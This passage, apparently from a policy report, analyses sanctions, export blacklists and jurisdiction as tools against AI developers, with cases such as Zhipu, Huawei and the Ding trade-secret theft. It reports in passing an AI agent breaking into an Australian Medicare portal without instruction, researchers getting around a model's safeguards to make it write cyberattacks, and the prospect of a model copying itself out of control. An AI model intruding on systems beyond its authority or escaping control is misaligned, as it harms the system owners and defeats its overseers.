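| UN sanctions lists | Those whom a Security Council resolution describes, such as supporters of particular armed groups | No |

The US cyber order is the best fit for an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems. A harmful effect is enough, so officials would not have to show that the developer intended it. However, the order's title refers to "malicious" activities, and Treasury guidance says these include deliberate acts. A developer could argue that its agent's unauthorised intrusion was neither malicious nor deliberate on its part. American judges usually defer to OFAC, but nobody has tested this argument. The EU's cyber rules also do not explicitly require intent, but their preamble recommends focusing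 on wilful attacks.

Since 2021, Australia's foreign minister has also been able to impose sanctions on a person or organisation that caused a significant cyber incident. Even if the minister could show that OpenAI had caused the Medicare intrusion, the modest damage would make it hard to call the incident significant.

The trade-secrets law makes mens rea unusually easy to show. The text on FindLaw defines "knowingly" to include cases where a person "should have known" of the conduct or result. Suppose a foreign developer tells an agent to improve a product, the agent copies an American rival's confidential code, and the developer profits from the results. The developer never ordered a theft, but US officials could argue that it should have known about the copying from its own records.

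The same law covers the chief executive and directors of a company that took part in a theft, benefited from it or supported it. The president must report whether each executive was personally involved, but the law prescribes an asset freeze and a visa ban for any foreign executive identified in the report, even one who was not involved. This comes close to punishing people for their position. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest, and the law expires in January 2030.

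A sanctions law for AI red lines could take the "should have known" test from sanctions on theft and apply it to a list of specified red-line violations. The law would then cover careless developers without requiring proof that anyone wanted the harm. Officials would still have to show what a competent developer should have known.

### Who has faced sanctions over AI

The United States first used the trade-secrets law in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian dealer in tools for exploiting software flaws. The dealer had bought tools from a manager at an American defence contractor, who received 87 months in prison, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*.

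On 19 October 2026 the State Department used the law in a case about AI. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In 2023 Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that trains and funds start-ups, gave Ding's company seed money in return for a stake.

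IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the State Department designated five organisations on three grounds. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in the theft or benefiting from it, and MiraclePlus of supporting it. The other three were two funds that MiraclePlus manages and a partnership that one of the funds owns. The department designated them for their ties to MiraclePlus and did not accuse them of taking part in the theft.

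The law offers a menu of twelve measures, and the president must choose at least five for each company. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows the same five for both funds and the partnership:

- a freeze on their property and a ban on transactions with them, except imports of goods
- a ban on American banks lending them more than $10 million in any 12 months
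- a ban on foreign-exchange transactions within US jurisdiction
- a ban on bank transfers within US jurisdiction
- a ban on Americans buying significant amounts of their shares or debt

The freeze has the most effect, since it already forbids almost everything else on the list. For these three, officials did not use other options, including the export blacklist and a ban on executives entering the United States. They also allowed until 19 January 2027 to wind down some transactions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). MiraclePlus's funds typically buy small stakes in young companies, so the 50 Percent Rule should not extend the freeze to most of those companies, though new American investors may still avoid them.

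China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The case shows that a government can punish a small AI company and its financiers together, but it concerned a theft by a person, not anything Zhisuan's software did.

In July 2026, the EU sanctioned the Russian technology company VK over surveillance. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1708* (2026) lists VK, its subsidiary Communication Platform, three makers of interception equipment, and an executive from each of these companies except VK. Communication Platform developed Max, a messaging app that sellers must install on every phone and tablet sold in Russia. The Council cited experts who say that Max can track users' locations and monitor their communications.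 It also accused VK of giving the authorities data about users who had criticised the war in Ukraine.

The OECD's *EU Sanctions Russian Firms for AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance and Human Rights Violations*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes this as an AI case, but the Council did not mention AI in its reasons. The Council did state that Russia's security service, the FSB, set the requirements for Max and supervised its development, so the government chose the conduct that led to the sanctions.

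In a case that did involve generative AI, the US Treasury designated the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and its director at the end of 2024 for interfering in that year's presidential election. According to the Treasury, the centre worked for Russian military intelligence, which helped pay for a server running AI tools. The centre used the tools to produce false stories for a network of at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, and they apparently worked as the centre intended.

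Intellexa, a group of companies behind the spyware Predator, is a closer match for a commercial developer. Predator can secretly take over a phone, and Intellexa's customers included governments. In March 2024 the Treasury designated the founder, Tal Dilian, a corporate specialist named Sara Hamou, and five companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. It added five more people and another company that September. The Treasury said that Predator's users had targeted American officials, journalists and policy experts. Intellexa sold a product made for spying, though it did not necessarily choose those victims.

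No state is known to have sanctioned a developer for something its AI model did without being told to. Australia did not do so after the Medicare intrusion.

The nearest software precedent is Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. OFAC sanctioned it in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and later sanctioned one of its founders. Parts of the service ran automatically, and nobody could alter or stop them. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning those parts, because nobody could own them and so they were not property. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

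The ruling would not protect a developer whose model runs on its own servers, since the company and its servers clearly have owners. The ruling could matter if a model had copied itself out of anyone's control. Officials could still designate the developer for its past conduct, but sanctions would not affect the copies.

### What sanctions have achieved

The most systematic evidence on targeted sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 researchers who studied UN sanctions imposed since 1991. Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho set out the findings in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016). The researchers divided 23 sanctions regimes into 63 episodes, starting a new episode whenever the sanctions or their aims changed substantially. They assessed three purposes separately:

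- Coercing means getting the target to change its behaviour. Sanctions were effective at this in 10% of episodes.
- Constraining means making the forbidden activity harder, for instance by cutting off money. The rate was 28%.
- Signalling means telling the target and others that it has broken a norm. The rate was 27%.

Specialists counted an episode as effective only if its purpose was largely met and the sanctions had contributed appreciably. They had to rely on judgement because no experiment can show what would have happened without the sanctions. The UN also almost always combined sanctions with diplomacy, peacekeepers or other pressure, which makes the effect of the sanctions hard to isolate.

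The targets were mostly governments, armed groups and terrorists with strong reasons to resist. A company that never wanted to cross a red line may give in more easily, because it would have to sacrifice only some speed and money. The 10% figure could therefore be too pessimistic for AI developers.

The study also does not measure deterrence. It examines only what happened after the Security Council imposed sanctions, when any earlier threat had already failed. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many threats succeed before sanctions are imposed, so studies of imposed sanctions miss them. Threats could also work on AI developers, but only if the developers know in advance what would trigger sanctions.

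Sanctions seem to have made Intellexa's business harder without ending it, which fits the figures for constraining targets better than those for coercing them. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future saw Predator's activity decline after the first sanctions and public exposure. By September 2024 they had found new servers, and in 2025 they identified what appeared to be a new customer in Mozambique.

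After the EU listed it, VK said that its services remained "available to users as normal", according to Euronews' *EU sanctions Russia's VK Company for helping expose Putin's critics* (2026). The Insider notes that Max LLC, not VK, had operated the app since the start of 2026, and that neither Max LLC nor its chief executive was on the list. The freeze might still extend to Max LLC if VK owns or controls it.

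The EU may not have expected to change VK's behaviour. Its diplomatic service (EEAS) wrote in *Brick by brick, the EU is dismantling Russia's war economy* (2026) that targeting such companies "reaffirms its commitment" to human rights. This is signalling in the consortium's sense. A signal could help establish a new AI red line, but it would not make a developer monitor its test runs.

### Which developers a freeze can hurt

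A freeze hurts a developer most when its money comes from abroad. EU rules forbid anyone under EU jurisdiction to make funds available to a sanctioned company, so European customers could no longer pay for its products and European investors could not put in more capital. Suppliers would want to end their contracts.

Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and a third of any European revenue it lost would have been profit. A two-year freeze would then cost it $4 billion. The earlier example had a 0.5 chance of detection and a 0.8 chance that outsiders act. At those odds, the $200 million precaution would save the developer only $96 million in expected penalties. The EU would need partners or a much longer freeze to raise the saving above $200 million. For a developer with 1% of its revenue in the EU, the saving would be less than $5 million.

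The United States can do more harm because of the dollar. When a company in Brazil pays one in Singapore in dollars, the payment usually passes through an American bank, which must stop it if either company is on the US sanctions list. But many of the leading developers are American, so the government with the most financial power over them is their own. An outside state such as Australia has no comparable power.

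A Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, raises money in yuan and gives its models away abroad has much less to lose. Its government could also compensate it for some of the damage. A US freeze would still complicate its purchases of foreign equipment and deter international banks from dealing with it, and secondary sanctions could scare off its overseas partners, but the developer's own losses might remain small.

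Individuals can be more exposed to sanctions than their companies. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, including Nicolas Guillou of France. Guillou told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. An AI executive with foreign investments and children at school abroad would have good reason to fear such treatment.

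A foreign travel ban has little effect on people who already cannot travel freely. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were in this position because the company's owner held their passports. Executives who do travel can respond to a ban only by improving the precautions they control, which is a reason to name the people who decide on testing and security rather than everyone with a senior title.

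### How a target can fight back

The leading case on the rights of people on sanctions lists concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a UN committee listed Kadi as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets because the UN required it. Neither body showed him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, ruling that a UN decision did not excuse the EU from respecting his rights to a defence, judicial review and property.

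The EU listed Kadi again after sending him a short summary of the reasons. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis. It found that none of the reasons given for listing Kadi had one. The UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012, after 11 years.

The dispute helped persuade the Security Council in 2009 to create an independent ombudsperson, who examines requests for removal from what is now the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list. People on other UN lists have weaker procedures for seeking removal. An AI developer on a new list would not automatically have access to the ombudsperson.

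In the United States, a target can petition OFAC or sue. Judges mainly consider whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence in the government's file, parts of which may be secret. Companies sometimes win. In 2021 a judge suspended a ban on American investment in Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics maker that the Defense Department had labelled a military company. The department had relied largely on Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry.

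Sanctions can also take effect before the courts have finished with a case. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but a judge later dismissed the espionage charges and imposed a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. Ding was appealing his conviction when the sanctions were imposed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If he wins his appeal, Zhisuan and its investors will not automatically come off the list.

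If a developer crossed a red line without choosing to, Kadi's second case would require EU officials to produce some solid evidence of what the developer did or failed to do. A public admission like OpenAI's would make that easy. If the only evidence came from intelligence agencies, officials might have to choose between revealing it and losing the case.

The delisting process also affects how well sanctions work. On 30 December 2025 OFAC delisted Hamou and two other people it had linked to Intellexa, but kept Dilian on the list. A US official told reporters that the three had petitioned for removal and shown that they were separating themselves from the group. Their removal gives other associates a reason to leave, but OFAC published no detailed account of what the three had done to get off the list. A developer is more likely to repair its safeguards if the listing specifies which repairs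 would end the freeze and who would verify them.

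## Export blacklists that cut a developer off from chips and cloud services

An export blacklist restricts a developer's access to supplies, above all advanced chips, rather than to its money, as an asset freeze does. The most powerful blacklist is the US Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the foreign factories that make them use American machines and software, so the US government can interrupt the supply of chips that never enter the United States.

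### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides whom to list. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a name, and the committee normally has to vote within 30 days. A majority is enough to add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the president.

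BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements* allows officials to blacklist a company if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They do not have to show that it broke a law or meant harm. The regulation also covers risks outside a company's control, for instance when its home government keeps preventing American inspectors from checking how it uses American goods.

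An unintended crossing of a red line fits this test more easily than it fits most sanctions laws. If a foreign developer's agent broke into an American network by mistake, officials could argue that the developer's weak safeguards made another break-in likely. But "contrary to foreign policy interests" is so broad that engineers can't tell from it which precautions would keep their company off the list.

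The same regulation bars BIS from putting American companies on the list. The US government could therefore list a Chinese developer that crossed a red line, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

A listed company's entry specifies which goods require a licence, often all goods subject to US export rules, and how officials will treat applications, usually with a presumption of denial. BIS can impose these restrictions without warning or public comment. The listing does not freeze the company's money, and Americans may still buy its products, so a US bank could keep using a listed developer's model.

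A company can ask the committee to remove it from the list, but it cannot appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department. Removal can depend as much on politics as on conduct. In January 2025 the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations in the same rule that added the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the rule (Federal Register, 2025), the removals would help the United States and India cooperate on energy. The rule mentions no change in the organisations' conduct.

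### Foreign factories and subsidiaries

The United States claims authority over some of the products made by chip factories in Taiwan. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, the seller needs an American licence if two conditions are met. First, the product must come directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose major equipment comes directly from such technology or software. Second, the seller must know that a listed company is a party to the sale or will use the product in its own equipment.

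This rule applies only to companies whose entries carry a particular footnote. BIS created the first such footnote for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020 and later added others for companies connected with supercomputers and chipmaking. Zhipu's entries had no footnote when BIS published them. This makes less difference because a separate rule covers advanced AI chips made abroad for Chinese companies, whether or not they are blacklisted.

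Subsidiaries are a weak point in these blacklists. In September 2025 BIS automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies, much as the Treasury's 50 Percent Rule does for asset freezes. It suspended the change within weeks as part of a trade deal with China (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025) and later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

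In the meantime BIS has to name each affiliate separately, as it did with ten Zhipu companies. A listed developer could set up a new affiliate and order through it. BIS can write to suppliers to tell them that the new company is a front, but it first has to discover the connection.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until recently, a Chinese developer that could not buy American chips could rent them in a foreign data centre. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, and only the results went to China. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

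A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a data centre that buys chips for other customers and later reassigns them to Chinese customers.

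"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a leading developer needs for a large training run. The threshold applies to the combined total of data centres that work as one, so a company cannot stay under it by spreading its work among them.

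Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

The remote-access rule makes it harder for a listed developer to get around the blacklist by renting computing power. But the rule depends on where a company is headquartered rather than on its conduct, so it treats careful and reckless Chinese developers alike. It may slow both without giving either a reason to take precautions.

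### A home state's letter to its own developer

The US government cannot put an American developer on the Entity List, but BIS can inform a single company by letter that a particular export now requires a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes such a letter to Anthropic, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June 2026. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

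According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would let users have the models search for unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but it did not exempt Fable 5. By then an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

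The lawsuit has some merit. BIS had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in the letter it treated access over the internet as an export, contrary to its earlier advice about cloud computing. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

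This case comes closer than any listing to one in which a developer crosses a red line without choosing to. Nobody suggested that Anthropic wanted its safeguards to fail. The government reacted to a weakness that others had found, and acted more to contain a danger than to punish anyone.

| | Entity listing | Letter to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can be the target | Foreign companies and people | A company within reach of US authority, including an American one |
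| What needs a licence | Goods that others supply to the target | The target's own models |
| Effect on existing models | None directly | Anthropic withdrew them worldwide |
| How it ends | Unanimous committee vote, or a decision higher up | The department can change the terms by writing again |

The home state could stop the use of a dangerous model and then relax the restriction in stages. Australia had no such power over OpenAI after the Medicare intrusion and could at most have kept the company's products out of the country.

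### What happened to four companies

The US government has cut several technology companies off from American supplies, with very different results.

| Company | Main US measure | Stated reason | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company | Ban on American supplies, April 2018 | False statements to officials after illegal exports | Stopped its main operations within a month, then settled |
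| Huawei | Entity List, May 2019, with tighter rules in 2020 | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran | Revenue fell by 29% in 2021 and had mostly recovered by 2024 |
| NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company | Entity List, November 2021 | Supplying spyware that governments used against journalists, officials and others | Financial crisis and job cuts, but it survived |
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | AI research that advanced China's military modernisation | Kept releasing models, and revenue grew rapidly |

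ZTE suffered the quickest damage, from a ban on American supplies rather than an entity listing. In 2017 it admitted illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to pay penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year supply ban but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept its promises, including one to discipline the employees responsible. In 2018 BIS found that ZTE had paid those employees full bonuses and lied about it, and activated the ban.

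ZTE depended on American parts such as Qualcomm's phone chips. On 9 May it announced that its main operations had ceased. President Donald Trump intervened after speaking with Chinese president Xi Jinping. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July.

An AI developer could face a suspended ban like ZTE's after a first, minor crossing. The company would know what it must do and what will happen if it does not, and monitors could check its precautions from inside. ZTE gave in quickly because it had no other suppliers and the United States offered it a way out. However, its offence was deliberate deception, which a company can choose to stop, while a developer might accept every condition and still fail to control its models.

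Huawei had more money, better engineers and more time. BIS listed it in May 2019 but issued temporary licences for over a year. BIS did not stop foreign factories from making Huawei's own chip designs until 2020, and Huawei stockpiled chips before the deadline that September. Even afterwards, officials made many exceptions to the presumption of denial. Between November 2020 and April 2021 they approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for Huawei's suppliers.

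The blacklisting still did Huawei heavy damage. Its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that the brand could survive. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The company's revenue reached 862 billion yuan in 2024, and its Ascend processors have become a leading Chinese substitute for Nvidia's AI chips.

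China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2019, but the American measures probably made that goal more urgent. They also turned Huawei from a customer of foreign chipmakers into a supplier to other Chinese companies that the United States might later want to cut off. A state that blacklists one foreign developer may therefore weaken its threat against the next one.

NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, spyware similar to Intellexa's Predator. BIS listed NSO because of how some of those governments used Pegasus. The case is therefore relevant to a developer whose users cross a red line, although NSO built its product for spying and chose its customers. Within weeks of the listing, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. In August 2022 NSO's chief executive stepped down and the company cut about 100 of its 700 jobs.

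The listing may have hurt NSO more by frightening lenders and customers than by depriving it of American equipment. But Apple sued NSO the same month, and Israel sharply cut the number of countries its firms could sell such tools to, so nobody can say how much of the crisis came from the listing alone. Four years later, after American investors had bought the company, NSO was still trying to get off the list.

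### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, is the most relevant of the four because it develops large AI models. When BIS listed it in January 2025, the company said it already had "all the core tech it needs" and expected no significant effect, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. Zhipu had good reason to reassure its customers, but its later record is consistent with the claim.

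Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-4.6 in late September. By August its models could run on Huawei's Ascend processors, and GLM-4.6 also ran on chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker. In January 2026 the company raised HK$4.35 billion (about $555 million) by selling shares in Hong Kong, and it released GLM-5 early that year. Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026) reports that Zhipu's revenue grew 132% in 2025 and that the company was speeding up its move to Chinese chips to meet demand.

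Zhipu then grew faster. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* shows revenue of 953.9 million yuan, five times the 190.9 million of a year earlier. Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters that the company spent more than twice its revenue on research and development and lost 2 billion yuan, down from 2.4 billion.

By September 2026, Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. This comparison comes from an American developer, and the House Homeland Security Committee cited it in a November 2026 report. NIST, the US standards institute, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) so far.

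The listing did not stop Zhipu. It may have slowed the company down, since nobody knows what Zhipu would have released with unlimited American chips. Zhipu's move to Chinese suppliers cannot be attributed to the listing either, because other Chinese developers have also moved towards domestic chips. Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips whether or not they were listed, and a guidance note from BIS (2026) confirms that this applied to their operations abroad.

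Zhipu's listing added restrictions on ordinary American goods and software, and a policy of refusing licences. That policy became more important in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions, which include outside testing and checks on customers. An unlisted rival might now get chips that BIS would presumably refuse Zhipu.

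It is also hard to judge the blacklisting's effect from Zhipu's strong sales, because demand for AI was growing everywhere. Revenue at MiniMax, a rival that was not blacklisted, rose by 283% in the same six months. Zhipu's revenue grew even faster, so the blacklisting evidently did not scare off its customers, who were free to keep buying.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer can legitimately use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. American developers forbid competitors to distill their models, and they accuse Chinese companies of doing so on a huge scale. In July 2026 US officials threatened to punish Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. The dispute became a test of whether such threats work against AI developers.

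Distillation should be easier to deter than a crossing in which a model acts without instructions, because people decide to do it. Engineers set up accounts, write the questions and feed the answers into training. A company that fears the penalty only has to stop.

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to the advisory, the companies extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, in millions of exchanges, using resellers that hid their identity and switching to another route when American companies blocked one.

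The advisory alleges that Moonshot took a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming assistant into believing it was a MiniMax product. It says the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. If so, the case for punishing the companies rather than China is weaker, because the government could have stopped them and did not.

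The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models copied. Such errors do not show that DeepSeek is innocent, and the agencies may have better evidence in secret. But a listed company could still use them to defend itself publicly, and they suggest that officials would have to prepare a case about something as technical as a model's behaviour very carefully.

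The agencies recommended defences rather than penalties, asking American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers. By October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, and it had decided not to list DeepSeek.

Then, in late November, BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six had links to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and the seventh was a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS acted over chips rather than distillation. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, the BIS rule cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not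 say that any diversion had occurred.

Officials were therefore willing to list companies on risk alone, and had good reason to believe the legal test would not stop them from listing the copiers too. Alibaba, which the agencies had accused by name in September, stayed off the list. On 20 November, the House committee's joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party included a group of recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Some in Congress evidently thought the penalties were still too light four months after the threats against Moonshot.

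It is hard to tell whether the threats changed anyone's behaviour, because the advisory mostly describes conduct before July. It reports that Z.AI had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, about a year and a half after BIS listed the company. BIS listed it over military research, not distillation, but the listing meant that the United States could no longer threaten Z.AI with the most obvious penalty.

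Other measures were having more effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times on 26 November and based on unnamed sources, describes delays at Z.AI and Moonshot. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

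That last figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off that has not happened, and a company that opposes the new rule may have reasons to stress the harm. If the forecast is right, losing rented chips would mean about one fewer major release a year for Moonshot. Giving up distillation would not prevent that loss, because the remote-access rule applies to Chinese companies in general. American policy was making distillation harder and slowing the companies that did it, but it offered them little in return for stopping.

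### What a listing leaves to threaten

Broad controls reduce the penalty that a listing can add. In the invented example with a 0.5 chance of detection and a 0.8 chance that outsiders act, the $200 million precaution was worthwhile only if the threatened loss exceeded about $8.3 billion. If losing all American technology would cost a Chinese developer $10 billion, the threat of a listing would be just strong enough.

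If controls on the whole country have already imposed $6 billion of that loss, the listing adds only $4 billion. The expected saving from the precaution then falls from $240 million to $96 million, so the developer skips it. A developer already on the list has even less reason to take the precaution.

The United States could restore some of its leverage by granting export licences that it can withdraw. A Chinese developer that received H200 chips on condition that it tested its models properly would again have something to lose. But the chips would also make the developer more capable, which American officials have been trying to prevent since 2022. They would have to choose between supplying chips to make Chinese developers more careful and withholding them to slow those developers down.

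A listing also comes too late for models that are already public. Once Zhipu or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, people download copies that neither the company nor any government can recall. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Listing DeepSeek afterwards would not have disabled the tool. The threat of a listing could only have helped earlier, by persuading the company to test the model for such uses or to keep the weights private.

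Even a developer that keeps its models private would feel the effects slowly. The chips it already owns keep working for years, and running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training a new one, so a listing mainly affects the next generation of models. If the current model caused the red-line violation, outsiders would need some other way to make the developer fix it or switch it off.

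Few governments besides the United States could seriously threaten to cut a developer off. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and South Korea produces much of their memory, while Australia makes nothing comparable. The four suppliers all depend on American security guarantees or trade, so none is likely to cut off OpenAI or Anthropic.

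China is the most likely exception. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American company that makes AI-guided drones and had sold some to Taiwan. Skydio lost its Chinese battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months. The American AI industry also uses Chinese minerals and components, so Beijing could seriously harm it. But most of the harm would fall on companies that make chips and electrical equipment for every developer, so it would be hard to punish only the developer that crossed a red line.

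## Regulators and courts reaching developers abroad

Any country can pass a law that covers foreign companies and rule that one has broken it, though making the company pay or comply is much harder. By contrast, few countries can cut a developer off from dollars or chips.

### Making law, hearing a case and enforcing the result

International lawyers distinguish three powers, which they call kinds of jurisdiction:

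- Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make law about certain conduct, including conduct abroad.
- Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of a court or regulator to hear a case about that conduct.
- Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to carry out the result, for instance by arresting someone, seizing money or blocking a website.

A country can lawfully forbid something a foreign developer does, and fine the developer for it, without having any way to collect the fine.

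The classic case on these limits arose from a collision on the high seas in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship and eight Turkish nationals died. After the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine for involuntary manslaughter. France objected that Turkey had no authority over a Frenchman's conduct aboard a French ship.

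The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927, with its president breaking a six-to-six tie. The court held that countries have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but that without permission a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory. Turkey had stayed within this limit because Demons had come ashore. If the *Lotus* had sailed straight home, Turkish police could not have followed it to France to arrest Demons.

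Later treaties changed the rule for collisions at sea, and many lawyers now think a state needs a real connection to foreign conduct before it may regulate it. The limit on enforcement still stands, so Australian police cannot search OpenAI's offices in San Francisco unless the US government agrees. American courts would also be unlikely to collect an Australian fine, under a principle Chief Justice John Marshall stated for the US Supreme Court in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

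A state's practical power over a foreign developer depends on what the developer has in that state. A court can seize a local bank account or data centre, police can search a local office, and a regulator can order the company to stop serving local customers. If the developer has none of these, officials may have to wait for an executive to visit.

### Who could claim authority over the Medicare intrusion

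International law recognises several grounds for applying a country's law to events that are partly or wholly foreign. Australia could invoke four of them against OpenAI for the break-in at the Medicare statistics portal, though they are not equally strong.

| Ground | Connection required | Strength in the Medicare case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | Part of the conduct, or its direct result, happens in the country | Strong, because the agent entered an Australian government system |
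| Effects | Conduct abroad causes substantial harm in the country | Moderate, because the known harm was small |
| Nationality of the victim | The conduct injures the country's citizens or institutions | Moderate, because states mostly use this ground for serious crimes such as terrorism |
| Protection of the state | The conduct threatens national security or essential government functions | Weak for health statistics, but stronger if an agent broke into a defence network |

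Australia's Criminal Code already applies territorial jurisdiction to unauthorised access to data from abroad if the result occurs at least partly in Australia, although the attorney-general must consent before prosecutors charge a foreigner over conduct entirely overseas. OpenAI's best defence would therefore concern its state of mind rather than its location.

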